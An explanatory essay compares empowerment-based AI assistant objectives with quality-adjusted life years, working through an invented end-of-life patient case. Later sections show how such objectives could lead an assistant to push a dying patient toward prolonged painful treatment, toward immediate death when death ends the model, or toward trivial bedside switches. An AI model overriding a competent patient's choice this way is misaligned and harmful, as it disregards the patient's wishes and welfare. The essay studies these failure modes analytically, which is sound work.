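# Length of life versus quality of life in empowerment objectives and in health-economic valuation

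## What do empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year measure?

Empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) both put a number on a person's situation. Empowerment comes from information theory and robotics, and measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. The QALY comes from health economics, and measures length of life, adjusted for its quality. The two measures can give conflicting results for seriously ill people, for whom a treatment may extend life but make it worse. This conflict now matters in practice because some AI researchers propose building assistants whose only objective is to increase the empowerment of the people they serve.

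### Empowerment, in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. They think the same preference explains why people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, quantifies this preparedness.

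In the simplest case, where every action has one certain result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes they could bring about and tell apart, measured in bits. A person who can reach 4 outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and a person who can reach 16 has 4 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes to choose between. Someone whose future will be the same whatever they do has 0 bits.

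Researchers first illustrated empowerment with a maze. An agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. At a dead end, walls block three of the moves, so the five actions lead to only two squares and its empowerment is 1 bit. Counting the squares reachable in several moves changes the figures, but empowerment at the dead end is still low.

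Empowerment falls when actions have uncertain results, because the agent has less control over what follows. The general formula, called channel capacity, accounts for this uncertainty. Empowerment depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it, so a woman who could go out every evening but never does has the same empowerment as her twin who goes out all the time. The lowest possible value is zero, and Salge and colleagues treat a fall to zero as equivalent to the agent's death.

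### Why build an assistant around it

An assistant meant to give people what they want first has to find out what that is. In one well-known approach, the assistance game, the machine treats the person's preferences as unknown and infers them from behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, doubt that this can work reliably, because people's goals change, behaviour does not fully determine what those goals are, and predictions of them stay uncertain.

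An empowerment assistant is an AI system whose objective is to raise or preserve a person's empowerment. It needs a model of how the person's actions affect the world, but it doesn't have to guess which outcome the person wants. If it keeps many outcomes within the person's reach, the one they want will probably be among them. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an assistant that doesn't know people's actual goals could be both safe and useful.

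Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on a small scale in programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a language model to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real decision. The training needed only existing code, not user ratings. Their theory uses effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actual behavior influences later states, rather than the greatest influence they could have. In a user study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

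That is decent evidence for the idea in a setting where a mistake wastes a few keystrokes. Nobody in the study was in pain or made a final choice, so the result has little bearing on a hospital ward.

Heitzig and Potham propose what can be called goal-based power instead of the classic measure, which they say has no clear connection to attaining goals. They define a goal as any possible condition of the world. For each goal, the assistant estimates how likely the person would be to reach it, allowing for the mistakes people make, and then adds up the results in a way that favours goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so the two measures look alike in simple cases.

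When more options make a choice confusing, an assistant maximizing classic empowerment would still offer as many as possible, whereas one maximizing goal-based power would stop once a longer menu caused too many errors. Heitzig and Potham support these claims with proofs and toy models and leave tests for later work.

### The QALY, in one line

One QALY is a year of life in full health, and any other stretch of life counts as its length in years multiplied by a weight for its health-related quality. Assefa, Feng and Mihaylova (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making*, a briefing for the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, give the example of a woman who will live three more years at a weight of 0.61:

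3 years × 0.61 = 1.83 QALYs

The weight is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead, and negative for states that count as worse than dead. In England, it is usually calculated from a questionnaire with five questions about how well people can move around, wash and dress themselves, and do their usual activities, how much pain they are in, and how anxious or depressed they feel. A formula based on the general public's judgements converts the answers into the weight.

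Unlike empowerment, the QALY already affects which treatments people get. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which medicines to fund, and since April 2026 its standard benchmark has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. In a 2026 review cited by Assefa and colleagues, 15 of 19 high-income countries use QALYs in such decisions, though only three have a formal threshold.

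### Where suffering enters

The definition of empowerment doesn't refer to how a situation feels, so pain lowers a person's empowerment only so far as it stops them from doing things. If two people confined to identical rooms can each bring about the same four outcomes, both have 2 bits of empowerment, even if one is comfortable and the other is in severe pain.

Salge and colleagues discuss pain as a mechanism comparable to empowerment. An animal that backs away from a fire because it hurts does not have to work out its risk of dying, and they propose empowerment as another substitute for that calculation. Goal-based power can take slightly more account of pain, since being free of pain could be one of the goals. But one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms makes a person's power depend only on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, whatever the goals are, so freedom from pain counts no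 more than any other goal.

The QALY multiplies time by a weight for how good that time is, and two of the five questions used to set the weight concern pain and distress. A bad year adds less to the total than a good one, and a sufficiently bad year subtracts from it. Empowerment cannot be negative, so under it no living state can score worse than death.

The contrast between empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year is only partly one between doing and feeling. Mobility, self-care and usual activities all concern what a person can do, so a quality weight combines these abilities with hedonic quality, which is how good or bad a life feels to the person living it. NICE's glossary also describes the score in terms of both carrying out daily activities and freedom from pain and mental disturbance.

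### Treatment, burden and comfort

The two measures differ on a choice that is familiar in medicine. In *Opinions on Care at the End of Life* (2013), the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) defines life-sustaining treatment, the American term for life-prolonging treatment, as treatment that prolongs life without reversing the underlying condition. Typical examples are resuscitation, breathing machines and intensive care, which can keep a patient with failing lungs alive but do not repair the lungs.

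Such treatment can itself burden the patient. Researchers on chronic illness often use "treatment burden" to mean the work that care creates. *Factors Associated with Treatment Burden in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* lists appointments, medication schedules, monitoring and paperwork, and separates these from the burden of the illness itself. For someone near the end of life, the term also has to cover the pain and side effects of treatment, dependence on others, and time spent in hospital. The US National Institute on Aging warns that even a feeding tube or a drip can make a dying person more uncomfortable, because the body can no longer digest the food and the extra fluid strains failing kidneys.

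The alternative, comfort care, aims to relieve symptoms and does not try to prolong life. The National Cancer Institute's definition of *comfort care* covers physical, emotional, social and spiritual support for people near the end of life who have stopped treatment meant to cure or control their disease. Patients who choose life-prolonging treatment can still receive pain relief. *Summary of goals of treatment*, a table for people deciding for stroke patients, lists pain relief under every course of care. It lists resuscitation, a breathing machine and intensive care only under the course whose goal is to keep the patient alive as long as possible.

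### The right to refuse

A competent patient, one with the capacity to make the decision in question, may refuse life-prolonging treatment. In *Withholding or withdrawing life sustaining treatment*, the AMA extends this right to any intervention, whether or not the patient is terminally ill and even if death is expected to follow. The AMA sees no ethical difference between not starting a treatment and stopping it, so a patient who agrees to a breathing machine can later have it withdrawn.

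British rules are similar. In *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them to start from a presumption in favour of prolonging life, but adds that there is no absolute obligation to do so regardless of the consequences or the patient's views. Doctors may not conclude that a patient lacks capacity just because others think the patient's decision is unwise. According to the GMC's *Legal annex*, they must respect a refusal of treatment from a patient who has capacity, and a doctor who objects must find a colleague who will carry out the patient's wishes.

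The law does not treat this kind of refusal as suicide. The best-known American statement of this is the US Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Three doctors and three gravely ill patients had challenged New York's ban on assisted suicide, arguing that a state that lets patients hasten their deaths by refusing life support cannot consistently forbid a lethal prescription. The Court rejected the comparison on grounds of cause and intent. A patient who refuses treatment dies of the underlying disease, whereas a patient who swallows a lethal drug dies of the drug. A patient who refuses treatment also may not want to die; the Court quoted an earlier New Jersey ruling that such patients may "fervently wish to live, but to do so free of unwanted medical technology". It conceded that the distinction can be unclear in some cases. It based the right to refuse on bodily integrity and freedom from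 unwanted touching, not on a general right to hasten death.

Because the right has that basis, patients do not have to show that refusing treatment would yield more QALYs or more bits of empowerment. The GMC's guidance includes something close to option-counting only for adults who lack capacity. Whoever decides for them must consider which course would be "least restrictive of the patient's future choices", alongside the patient's values and preferences. Patients who can decide for themselves choose which considerations matter and how much.

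### An invented case

The patient and all the numbers in this example are invented. A 78-year-old with advanced lung disease, who is competent to decide, can choose either repeated intensive care, with a breathing machine whenever the lungs fail, or comfort care at home.

| | Repeated intensive care | Comfort care at home |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life | 12 months | 5 months |
| Quality weight | 0.2 | 0.55 |
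| Empowerment in each month | 2 bits | 4 bits |

Two bits correspond to control over two independent yes-or-no matters, such as whether a visitor comes and whether the radio is on. Four bits correspond to four such matters, which at home might include sitting in the garden or sharing a meal. A real patient's count would be far higher and would depend on how finely the outcomes are divided, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The case also leaves out the uncertainty of a real prognosis by treating the months as certain and keeping the weights and bits the same until death, when both measures are zero.

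## How does an empowerment objective weigh staying alive against how life feels?

An empowerment objective gives weight to staying alive because a dead person can't influence anything. It gives weight to how life feels only when the feeling changes what the person can do. Both results follow from the formula for empowerment, as do some stranger results. For example, under one version of the objective, a dying patient does best to die at once.

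### The formula

For a person in situation *s*, Salge and colleagues define empowerment as

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S* | *s*)

Here *A* is a series of *n* actions, and *S* is what the person's senses register after the last of them. The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the result. It equals the uncertainty about the result for someone who does not know the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who does:

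I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

The "max" covers every possible way of choosing the actions, including ways the person would never use.

If every series of actions has one certain result, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number, which is the counting rule behind the invented case:

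E(*s*) = log₂ (number of distinguishable results)

When results are unreliable, the second term is no longer zero. If the patient asks for the window to be open or shut and the staff get it wrong one time in ten, that choice is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1.

The number of actions, *n*, matters a great deal near the end of life because the formula depends only on the state after the last action. Suppose the patient in the invented case takes one action a month. Three months ahead, the patient is alive under either plan and has more options at home. Six months ahead, a patient who chose comfort care has died, so every series of actions ends in the same state. Their empowerment today is therefore log₂ 1, or 0 bits, and intensive care scores higher. Thirteen months ahead, both plans score 0. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues,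 2025) makes the general point that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions.

### Effective empowerment

Adding up influence over time avoids this sudden jump. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, do so in their definition of effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ), over all times *t*

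In this formula, *a*ₜ is the person's action at time *t*, and *s*⁺ is a randomly chosen later state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight and sets how far ahead *s*⁺ tends to lie. The formula uses the way people actually behave, so it has no "max". An assistant with this objective would reduce the person's influence now if that led the person to states with more influence later.

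The value of γ determines whether death affects the objective. Ellis and colleagues set it to 0 in the theory behind their coding assistant, so only the person's next action counts. That is reasonable for completing a line of code, but a medical assistant with the same setting would ignore any death that came later than the next action.

### Why death scores zero

A dead person can do nothing to change their later state. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this in reinforcement learning terms by treating death as a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave whatever action it takes. Since every action has the same result, the agent's empowerment is zero.

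An agent that maximizes its own empowerment therefore avoids dying, even if nobody has programmed a penalty for death. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reports this behaviour in a simulated world of blocks with a stream of lava. In some runs, the agent also used a block to bridge the lava, because the bridge gave it more places to go.

No living state can score below death, because mutual information cannot be negative. A living person who cannot affect anything scores 0, the same as a dead person.

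*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects to a related family of objectives, which reward an agent for keeping its future varied, whether or not it controls the variety. Researchers who test such agents usually treat death as a state with no variety. The paper argues that death physically increases variety, because a dead body dissolves into its surroundings and the result is more disordered than a living body. Death should then attract such an agent. The objection does not apply to empowerment, which requires control, because a dead person selects none of the vast number of states that the decaying body passes through.

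### A will can outlast the person

The score near death also depends on what counts as the later state. Salge and colleagues define it by what the person senses, so influence counts only if the person can perceive it. Myers and colleagues use the state of the whole world and don't separately record what the person perceives.

A dying patient can influence the world after death, for instance by making a will. A choice among eight beneficiaries carries 3 bits. Those bits count after the patient's death if empowerment measures influence on the later state of the world, but not if it measures influence on what the patient later senses.

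The penalty for a short life depends on whether the formula measures later states by what the patient senses or by the state of the world. Suppose γ is 0.9 a month. At the start, 59% of the later states that the formula samples lie more than 5 months ahead, when a patient who chose comfort care is dead. Only 28% lie more than 12 months ahead. If the formula measures what the patient senses, all the states after death are alike, so choosing comfort care reduces the patient's influence even during the months when they are alive. If it measures the world, the patient's earlier actions can still affect those states. Under either measure, the months after death add nothing of their own, because the patient takes no new actions then.

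### Where pain could enter

Pain affects classic empowerment only when it makes an action impossible. If a patient could walk to the garden but stays in bed because walking hurts, the garden still counts as reachable.

Effective empowerment does fall in that case, because it depends on what the patient actually does. But someone who is content to stay in bed gets the same low score. Ellis and colleagues show that an action's effective empowerment cannot exceed its unpredictability, so people with fixed habits score low however much they enjoy those habits.

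Pain can even raise the empowerment score. A patient with a pump that delivers painkillers on demand can choose between pain and relief, and that choice is worth up to 1 bit. If nurses keep the same patient comfortable all the time, the patient loses the choice and the score falls by up to 1 bit.

Christov-Moore and colleagues draw on a theory that would connect feeling and empowerment more closely. In this theory, a feeling is good or bad depending on whether the agent's prospects of survival are improving or getting worse. If pain were only a forecast of survival, an objective that tracked future options would already cover much of what makes pain matter. But the objective would still miss the pain of a dying patient whose prognosis is settled. Relief would matter a great deal to that patient even though it would not improve the forecast.

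### The invented case in bits

The simplest way to compare the patient's two options is to add up the bits for each month:

Intensive care: 12 months × 2 bits = 24

Comfort care: 5 months × 4 bits = 20

Intensive care scores slightly higher, but a modest discount reverses the order. If each month counts for 5% less than the one before, intensive care still leads, 18.4 to 18.1. At 6%, comfort care leads, 17.7 to 17.5.

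An assistant that counted this way would sometimes favour the shorter life, because treatment can leave the patient with too little to decide. If the breathing machine leaves the patient only 1 bit a month, the totals are 12 bits for intensive care and 20 for comfort care. The two options tie when intensive care leaves about 1.7 bits a month.

To isolate pain, give both options 3 bits a month. Suppose that the patient is in severe pain throughout intensive care and comfortable at home:

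Intensive care: 12 months × 3 bits = 36

Comfort care: 5 months × 3 bits = 15

Making the pain worse changes neither total. If two lives offer the same options each month, the longer one scores higher, no matter how it feels.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one. Being comfortable for a few months can be such a state.

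### Goal-based power

Heitzig and Potham define their alternative in steps, starting with one person's chance of reaching one goal and ending with the long-term power of a whole population.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise γ × the expected capability in the next state, or 0 if the model has ended |
| Individual power | log₂ Σ capability^ζ, over all possible goals |
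| Present power of a population | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), over all people |
| Long-term power | −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ δᵗ × 2^(−η × present power))^ρ, over present and future times |

Capability is the probability of reaching a goal, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which favours goals the person can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality between people, η sets the aversion to inequality between times, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. The assistant's own discount factor is δ.

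The last two formulas are easier to follow as penalties. With ξ and η at 1, a person with *b* bits adds a penalty of 2⁻ᵇ in each period, which is 1 for zero bits, 1/2 for one, 1/4 for two and 1/16 for four. The lower the total penalty, the greater the long-term power. The first bit lowers the penalty by 1/2, but the fourth lowers it by only 1/16, so taking away a person's last options matters far more than adding options for someone who already has many. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because their main worry is people losing power altogether. At these settings, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing their only bit.

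Heitzig and Potham do not apply the equations to dying patients. The results below are calculated from their equations but are not their claims. The calculations assume a single person, ξ and η equal to 1, and no discounting. Nothing in the invented case is uncertain, so ρ does not affect the ranking.

Suppose first that death is a lasting state with 0 bits, so that each month spent dead costs 1. Over 12 months, the costs are:

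Intensive care: 12 × 1/4 = 3.0

Comfort care: 5 × 1/16 + 7 × 1 = 7.3

Intensive care now ranks well ahead, because nearly all of comfort care's penalty comes from the seven months after death. Even with unlimited options at home for five months, comfort care would still have a penalty of 7.0. Reducing intensive care to 1 bit a month, which reversed the ranking when the bits were simply added, raises its penalty only to 6.0. Discounting does little to help comfort care either, and intensive care still ranks ahead at a steep 25% a month.

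Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses at random, with higher odds for options with better scores, and a parameter sets how strongly the scores affect the odds. If only these 12 months counted, it would choose intensive care 71% of the time with the parameter at 1 and 99% of the time with it at 5. These figures apply when the assistant is left to choose, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to carry out a person's orders eventually.

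The same lean towards survival appears outside these equations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions (the rules that score outcomes for a learning algorithm) have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. Turner was studying AI systems that protect themselves, but the reasoning also applies to an assistant that treats all of a person's possible goals alike. Most goals require the person to be alive, so such an assistant leans towards survival even before the particular patient's wishes are taken into account.

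Myers and colleagues use a similar average to prove that raising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward. The proof assumes that people's reward functions are spread evenly over all possible ones, that people pursue their rewards fairly rationally, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The first assumption fits poorly for a patient who wants above all to be free of pain.

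### How death is modelled

The result for goal-based power depends on whether the programmer treats death as a lasting state or ends the model when the patient dies, a choice the programmer might regard as a technicality. If the model ends at death, the final state counts only once, with a penalty of 1. The total penalty is then 1.0 for dying immediately, 1.3 for comfort care and 4.0 for intensive care.

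| Variant of the case | Death lasts: intensive care / comfort care | Death ends the model: intensive care / comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.0 / 7.3 | 4.0 / 1.3 |
| Intensive care leaves 1 bit | 6.0 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 1.3 |
| Both options leave 3 bits | 1.5 / 7.6 | 2.5 / 1.6 |

Lower costs are better, so ending the model reverses every row. An assistant with this objective would then favour immediate death in every row, because each month of life adds some cost, however many options the patient has.

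The cause is an axiom from Heitzig and Potham, which requires that adding a final state in which everyone is all-powerful leave long-term power unchanged. The axiom keeps the measure focused on people who lack power, but it also means that leaving a period out has the same effect as giving everyone unlimited power during it. When the model ends at a patient's death, the months after it count as if the patient were all-powerful.

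Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that if death ends an idealized learning agent's experience, the agent behaves as though death brought a reward of exactly 0 for ever. It therefore avoids certain death when its other rewards are positive and seeks death when they are all negative. Shifting every reward from a scale of 0 to 1 down to a scale of −1 to 0 is enough to turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

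Summed bits are never negative, so under that rule it makes no difference whether the model continues after death or stops there. The penalties in goal-based power act as negative rewards, so a model that stops at death makes stopping attractive. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a learning algorithm could use these negative quantities as its reward.

A similar problem arises with more than one person. Suppose the patient has 2 bits and a daughter has 4. They add 1/4 and 1/16 to the sum, and a larger sum means less present power. The pair's present power is 1.7 bits. If the patient dies and stays in the sum with 0 bits, present power falls to −0.1. If the programmer drops the dead from the sum, present power rises to 4 bits, so the patient's death increases the family's measured power. Heitzig and Potham warn that, in very large settings, their approach will probably face problems about who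 counts, like those in population ethics.

Even a lasting death can score above 0 bits, because capability counts goals that come about whether or not the person caused them. If the world after the patient's death is certain to pass through four of the listed goals, such as a repaired roof or a garden in flower, the dead patient scores 2 bits before discounting, the same as the living patient in intensive care. Death carries the full penalty of 1 a month only if the programmer represents it as a single unchanging state in which nothing else on the list can happen.

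A careful designer could avoid these faults by keeping the dead in the population, modelling death as permanent and assigning it 0 bits of empowerment. But the designer would first have to notice the problem, and fixing it restores the strong bias towards survival.

### How the two kinds of measure relate

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect classic empowerment to goal-based power through a third quantity. They call it goal revelation, meaning how much an observer could learn, from what happens, about which goal a person was pursuing. Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

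floor set by goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence of actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

If people can reliably reach their goals, an observer can usually work out which goal they had, and their actions must have had some influence. Raising goal-based power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the other quantities. This minimum is calculated from individual power and assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. Raising the other quantities does not guarantee any goal-based power, because a person can have a great deal of influence and still be unable to reach any goal.

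Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with two interfaces for a person who might have any of four goals. The first is a board with seven switches that affect none of the goals, all of which are out of reach. In each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second interface disables the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they want with certainty. It allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the switchboard.

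The same thing could happen in a hospital room. Three on-off controls at the bedside, say for a lamp, a fan and a television, would raise the patient in intensive care from 2 bits to 5, and the 12-month total from 24 to 60, compared with 20 for comfort care at home. Goal-based power avoids this only if the list of goals excludes such settings. Heitzig and Potham discuss making every possible state a goal so that designers wouldn't have to draw up a list, but then these settings would count again.

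Influence and attainment also diverge when a person reliably gets the wrong result. Suppose a patient has two possible wishes and their carers fulfil the right one 90% of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the carers mix up the two requests, so that each request produces the outcome meant for the other, the patient never gets what they want and goal-based power collapses. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer learns exactly as much as before.

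The measures also disagree in ordinary, less extreme situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was mixed up. The same state ranked best under empowerment and goal revelation 58% of the time, and under goal revelation and the floor from goal-based power 42% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective on its own.

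They also drop Heitzig and Potham's assumption that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal. That assumption keeps individual power from going below zero. Without it, a living person can score lower than a dead person whose score is 0. In Heitzig and Potham's own example of negative power, each of four goals comes about with a probability of one in four, whatever the person does, so individual power is −2 bits. The score is negative because the outcome is left to chance, not because the person suffers, and it would be the same if all four outcomes were pleasant.

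## How do quality-adjusted life years trade length against quality?

The QALY sets an explicit exchange rate between length and quality. At a quality weight of 0.5, two years of life count as much as one year in full health. The weights come from surveys in which members of the public say how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid poor health. People can also rate a state as worse than being dead, which classic empowerment cannot represent.

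### The formula and the invented case

For a life that passes through several states of health,

QALYs = Σ (quality weight × years in the state)

Time after death has a weight of 0. When health changes gradually, analysts usually connect the measured weights with straight lines and take the area under them. A year in which the weight falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 counts as 0.5 QALYs.

The weights in the invented case stay the same until death, so each option needs only one multiplication:

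Intensive care: 1 year × 0.2 = 0.20 QALYs

Comfort care: 5/12 of a year × 0.55 = 0.23 QALYs

Comfort care yields about 0.03 more QALYs than intensive care, the equivalent of 11 days in full health. The ranking reverses if the weight for intensive care rises from 0.2 to just over 0.23. Because comfort care lasts 5/12 as long, intensive care yields more QALYs whenever its weight is more than 5/12, or 42%, of the weight for comfort care. In the invented case, the intensive care weight is 36% of the comfort care weight.

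Without a discount, the total in bits was higher for intensive care, 24 to 20. The two measures differ more sharply when the patient's pain gets worse and their options stay the same. The bits do not change, but lowering the quality weight from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the QALYs from intensive care. At a weight of −0.1, the year of intensive care comes to −0.10 QALYs, less than the 0 for dying immediately.

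Economists adjusted life years for quality before the term QALY existed. In 1968 Herbert Klarman and colleagues compared treatments for kidney failure and assumed that a year with a transplant was worth 1.25 years on dialysis. George Torrance and colleagues developed survey methods to measure such weights in the early 1970s, and Milton Weinstein and William Stason's 1977 account of cost-effectiveness analysis helped make the QALY a standard tool.

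### The time trade-off

The main survey method is the time trade-off. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a blistering skin disease, describes the usual procedure. An interviewer presents a state of health and asks the person to imagine choosing between ten years in that state and a shorter time, *t* years, in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer adjusts *t* until the person has no preference between the two lives. The quality weight is then *t* divided by 10.

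Suppose the state involves constant pain and needing help to wash. Someone would choose 8 years in full health over 10 years in that state, but would choose the 10 years over 4 years in full health. They cannot decide between the 10 years and 5.5 years in full health. They would therefore give up 4.5 of the 10 years to be well, so their weight for the state is 5.5/10, or 0.55. A weight of 0.2, like the one for intensive care in the invented case, means they would give up 8 of the 10 years.

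The answer also reflects how much people care about the distant future. Someone who cares little about years nine and ten will give them up easily, which makes the health state look worse than they think it is.

### The standard gamble

In the standard gamble, people accept a risk of death instead of giving up years. They imagine either staying in the state of health for certain or taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them at once. The interviewer changes *p* until they cannot choose. Since full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the treatment is worth

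*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and the weight for the state is also *p*. A person who would accept a 45% risk of death, but no more, gives the state a weight of 0.55.

The answer here depends partly on attitudes to risk. A cautious person might refuse any risk of death above 20% and so give the same state a weight of 0.8, even if they dislike it just as much. The two methods can therefore produce different weights for the same person and state.

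### Values below zero

The time trade-off described so far cannot produce a negative weight. A person who would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the state will accept any *t*, even 0, so the method cannot measure how strongly they feel.

The current international protocol, the composite time trade-off, gives such people a different choice. One life now begins with ten years in full health, followed by ten years in the bad state. The other is *t* years in full health and then death. If someone cannot choose when *t* is 6, the bad decade has cancelled out four good years, and the weight is

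(6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4

The lowest possible answer is *t* = 0, which gives −1.

The 1990s survey behind the older UK weights used another method. People compared dying at once with a ten-year life that began in the bad state and ended in full health. If *x* good years just made up for 10 − *x* bad ones, the weight was −*x* / (10 − *x*). Someone who needed 9.75 good years to make up for three bad months gave the state a weight of −39. OHE, a British health-economics research organisation, contrasts this minimum with the current protocol's minimum of −1. The researchers later rescaled the 1990s answers to bring the extreme values closer to zero.

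The standard gamble can also give a weight below zero to a health state that people consider worse than death. People compare certain death with a treatment that either restores full health or leaves them in that state. If they find the two options equally good when the chance of full health is one in four, the state's weight is −1/3.

The design of the survey therefore limits how much suffering can count. With a minimum weight of −1, a year of the worst agony can cancel out at most one year in full health. Schneider objects to negative weights in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, charging that QALYs are unjust to disabled people.

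### What the formula assumes

Multiplying a weight by a length of time makes sense only if value is proportional to time, so that twelve months in a state are worth twelve times as much as one month. Health economists call the corresponding pattern in survey answers constant proportional trade-off. A person who would give up 4 years out of 10 to escape a state should also give up 8 years out of 20, or 4 months out of 10. Someone who cares less about distant years will break this rule even when comparing two lives in full health.

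The formula also assumes that the quality weight does not depend on how long the state lasts, so life on a breathing machine has the same weight in its first week as in its fiftieth. But people might adapt to a state or find it harder to bear over time.

Simple addition also makes the order of events irrelevant. Three months of harsh treatment followed by nine good months score the same as nine good months followed by three harsh ones, though many people would accept the first sequence for the recovery and dread the second. When survival is uncertain, analysts usually average the possible totals, so an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death counts the same as five healthy years for certain.

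These assumptions let analysts apply a weight from a question about ten-year lives to the hypothetical patient with months left, for whom it might not otherwise be valid.

### Maximal endurable time

Some people can accept a very poor health state for a while but would not want it to continue. Their maximal endurable time is the point after which they would not want more time in that state.

Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults by video in 2021. Each person made about 16 choices between imagined lives of different lengths and qualities and explained their reasoning. Almost half preferred a very poor health state to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in that state to a longer one. One of them spoke of being able to "soldier on" for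 a time. The length this group thought best ranged from three months to two years.

No single quality weight can describe such a preference, because a positive weight makes more time in the state always better, while a negative weight makes any time in it worse than none.

Suppose the patient in the invented case would give intensive care a weight of 0.2 for the first three months and −0.1 after that:

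First 3 months: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

Next 9 months: 0.75 × −0.1 = −0.075

The full year comes to −0.025 QALYs, while stopping after three months would give 0.05. If a survey asked about ten years instead, the long bad stretch would outweigh the first three months, and the person's answer would imply an average weight of about −0.09. An analyst who applied that weight to a three-month stay would conclude that the patient was better off dead, although the patient would welcome those three months. Summing bits gives the opposite error, because another month with 2 bits always raises the total.

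Other answers conflicted with proportional value in different ways. Most participants especially valued the last few weeks of life as time to say goodbye, settle their affairs and pass on computer passwords. For them, the first weeks of any remaining life are worth more than the same number of later weeks. Some participants saw almost no difference between living 15 and 18 more years. Only two gave explanations that matched constant proportional trade-off.

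Some participants did not multiply health by time. If both lives involved the same level of pain, they disregarded pain when comparing them, even when one life was years longer and so contained years more pain. Peasgood and colleagues cite an earlier statistical analysis that found the same pattern on a larger scale. Its best fit to the survey answers came from assuming that most people judged health and length separately.

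One participant gave contradictory answers. Thinking of their family, they preferred three years in the worst state on the questionnaire to immediate death. Later, thinking of a heart attack as a quick and clean end, they preferred immediate death to six months in a milder state. The researchers warn against discarding such answers as careless, since the participant was paying attention and had different reasons each time.

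There is good evidence that maximal endurable time exists. Researchers first described it in 1982 and have since observed it with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. The 21 volunteers in this study came from a commercial survey panel, and most were imagining illnesses they did not have, so their answers cannot show how common it is among people who are really ill.

### The new UK weights

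England's quality weights are based on a five-question form called the EQ-5D. The original version offers three answers to each question, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states of health. The newer EQ-5D-5L offers five, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125. A value set is a table that assigns a quality weight to each combination of answers.

Until 2026, NICE used the value set from the 1990s and converted answers from the newer form to fit it. A value set for the newer form, based on interviews in England, appeared in 2018, but NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers questioned some of the interviews and the statistical modelling.

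Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) supplied a replacement in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, using the composite time trade-off. The interviews took place from January to September 2023, and each person valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated weights for the other 3,000 or so.

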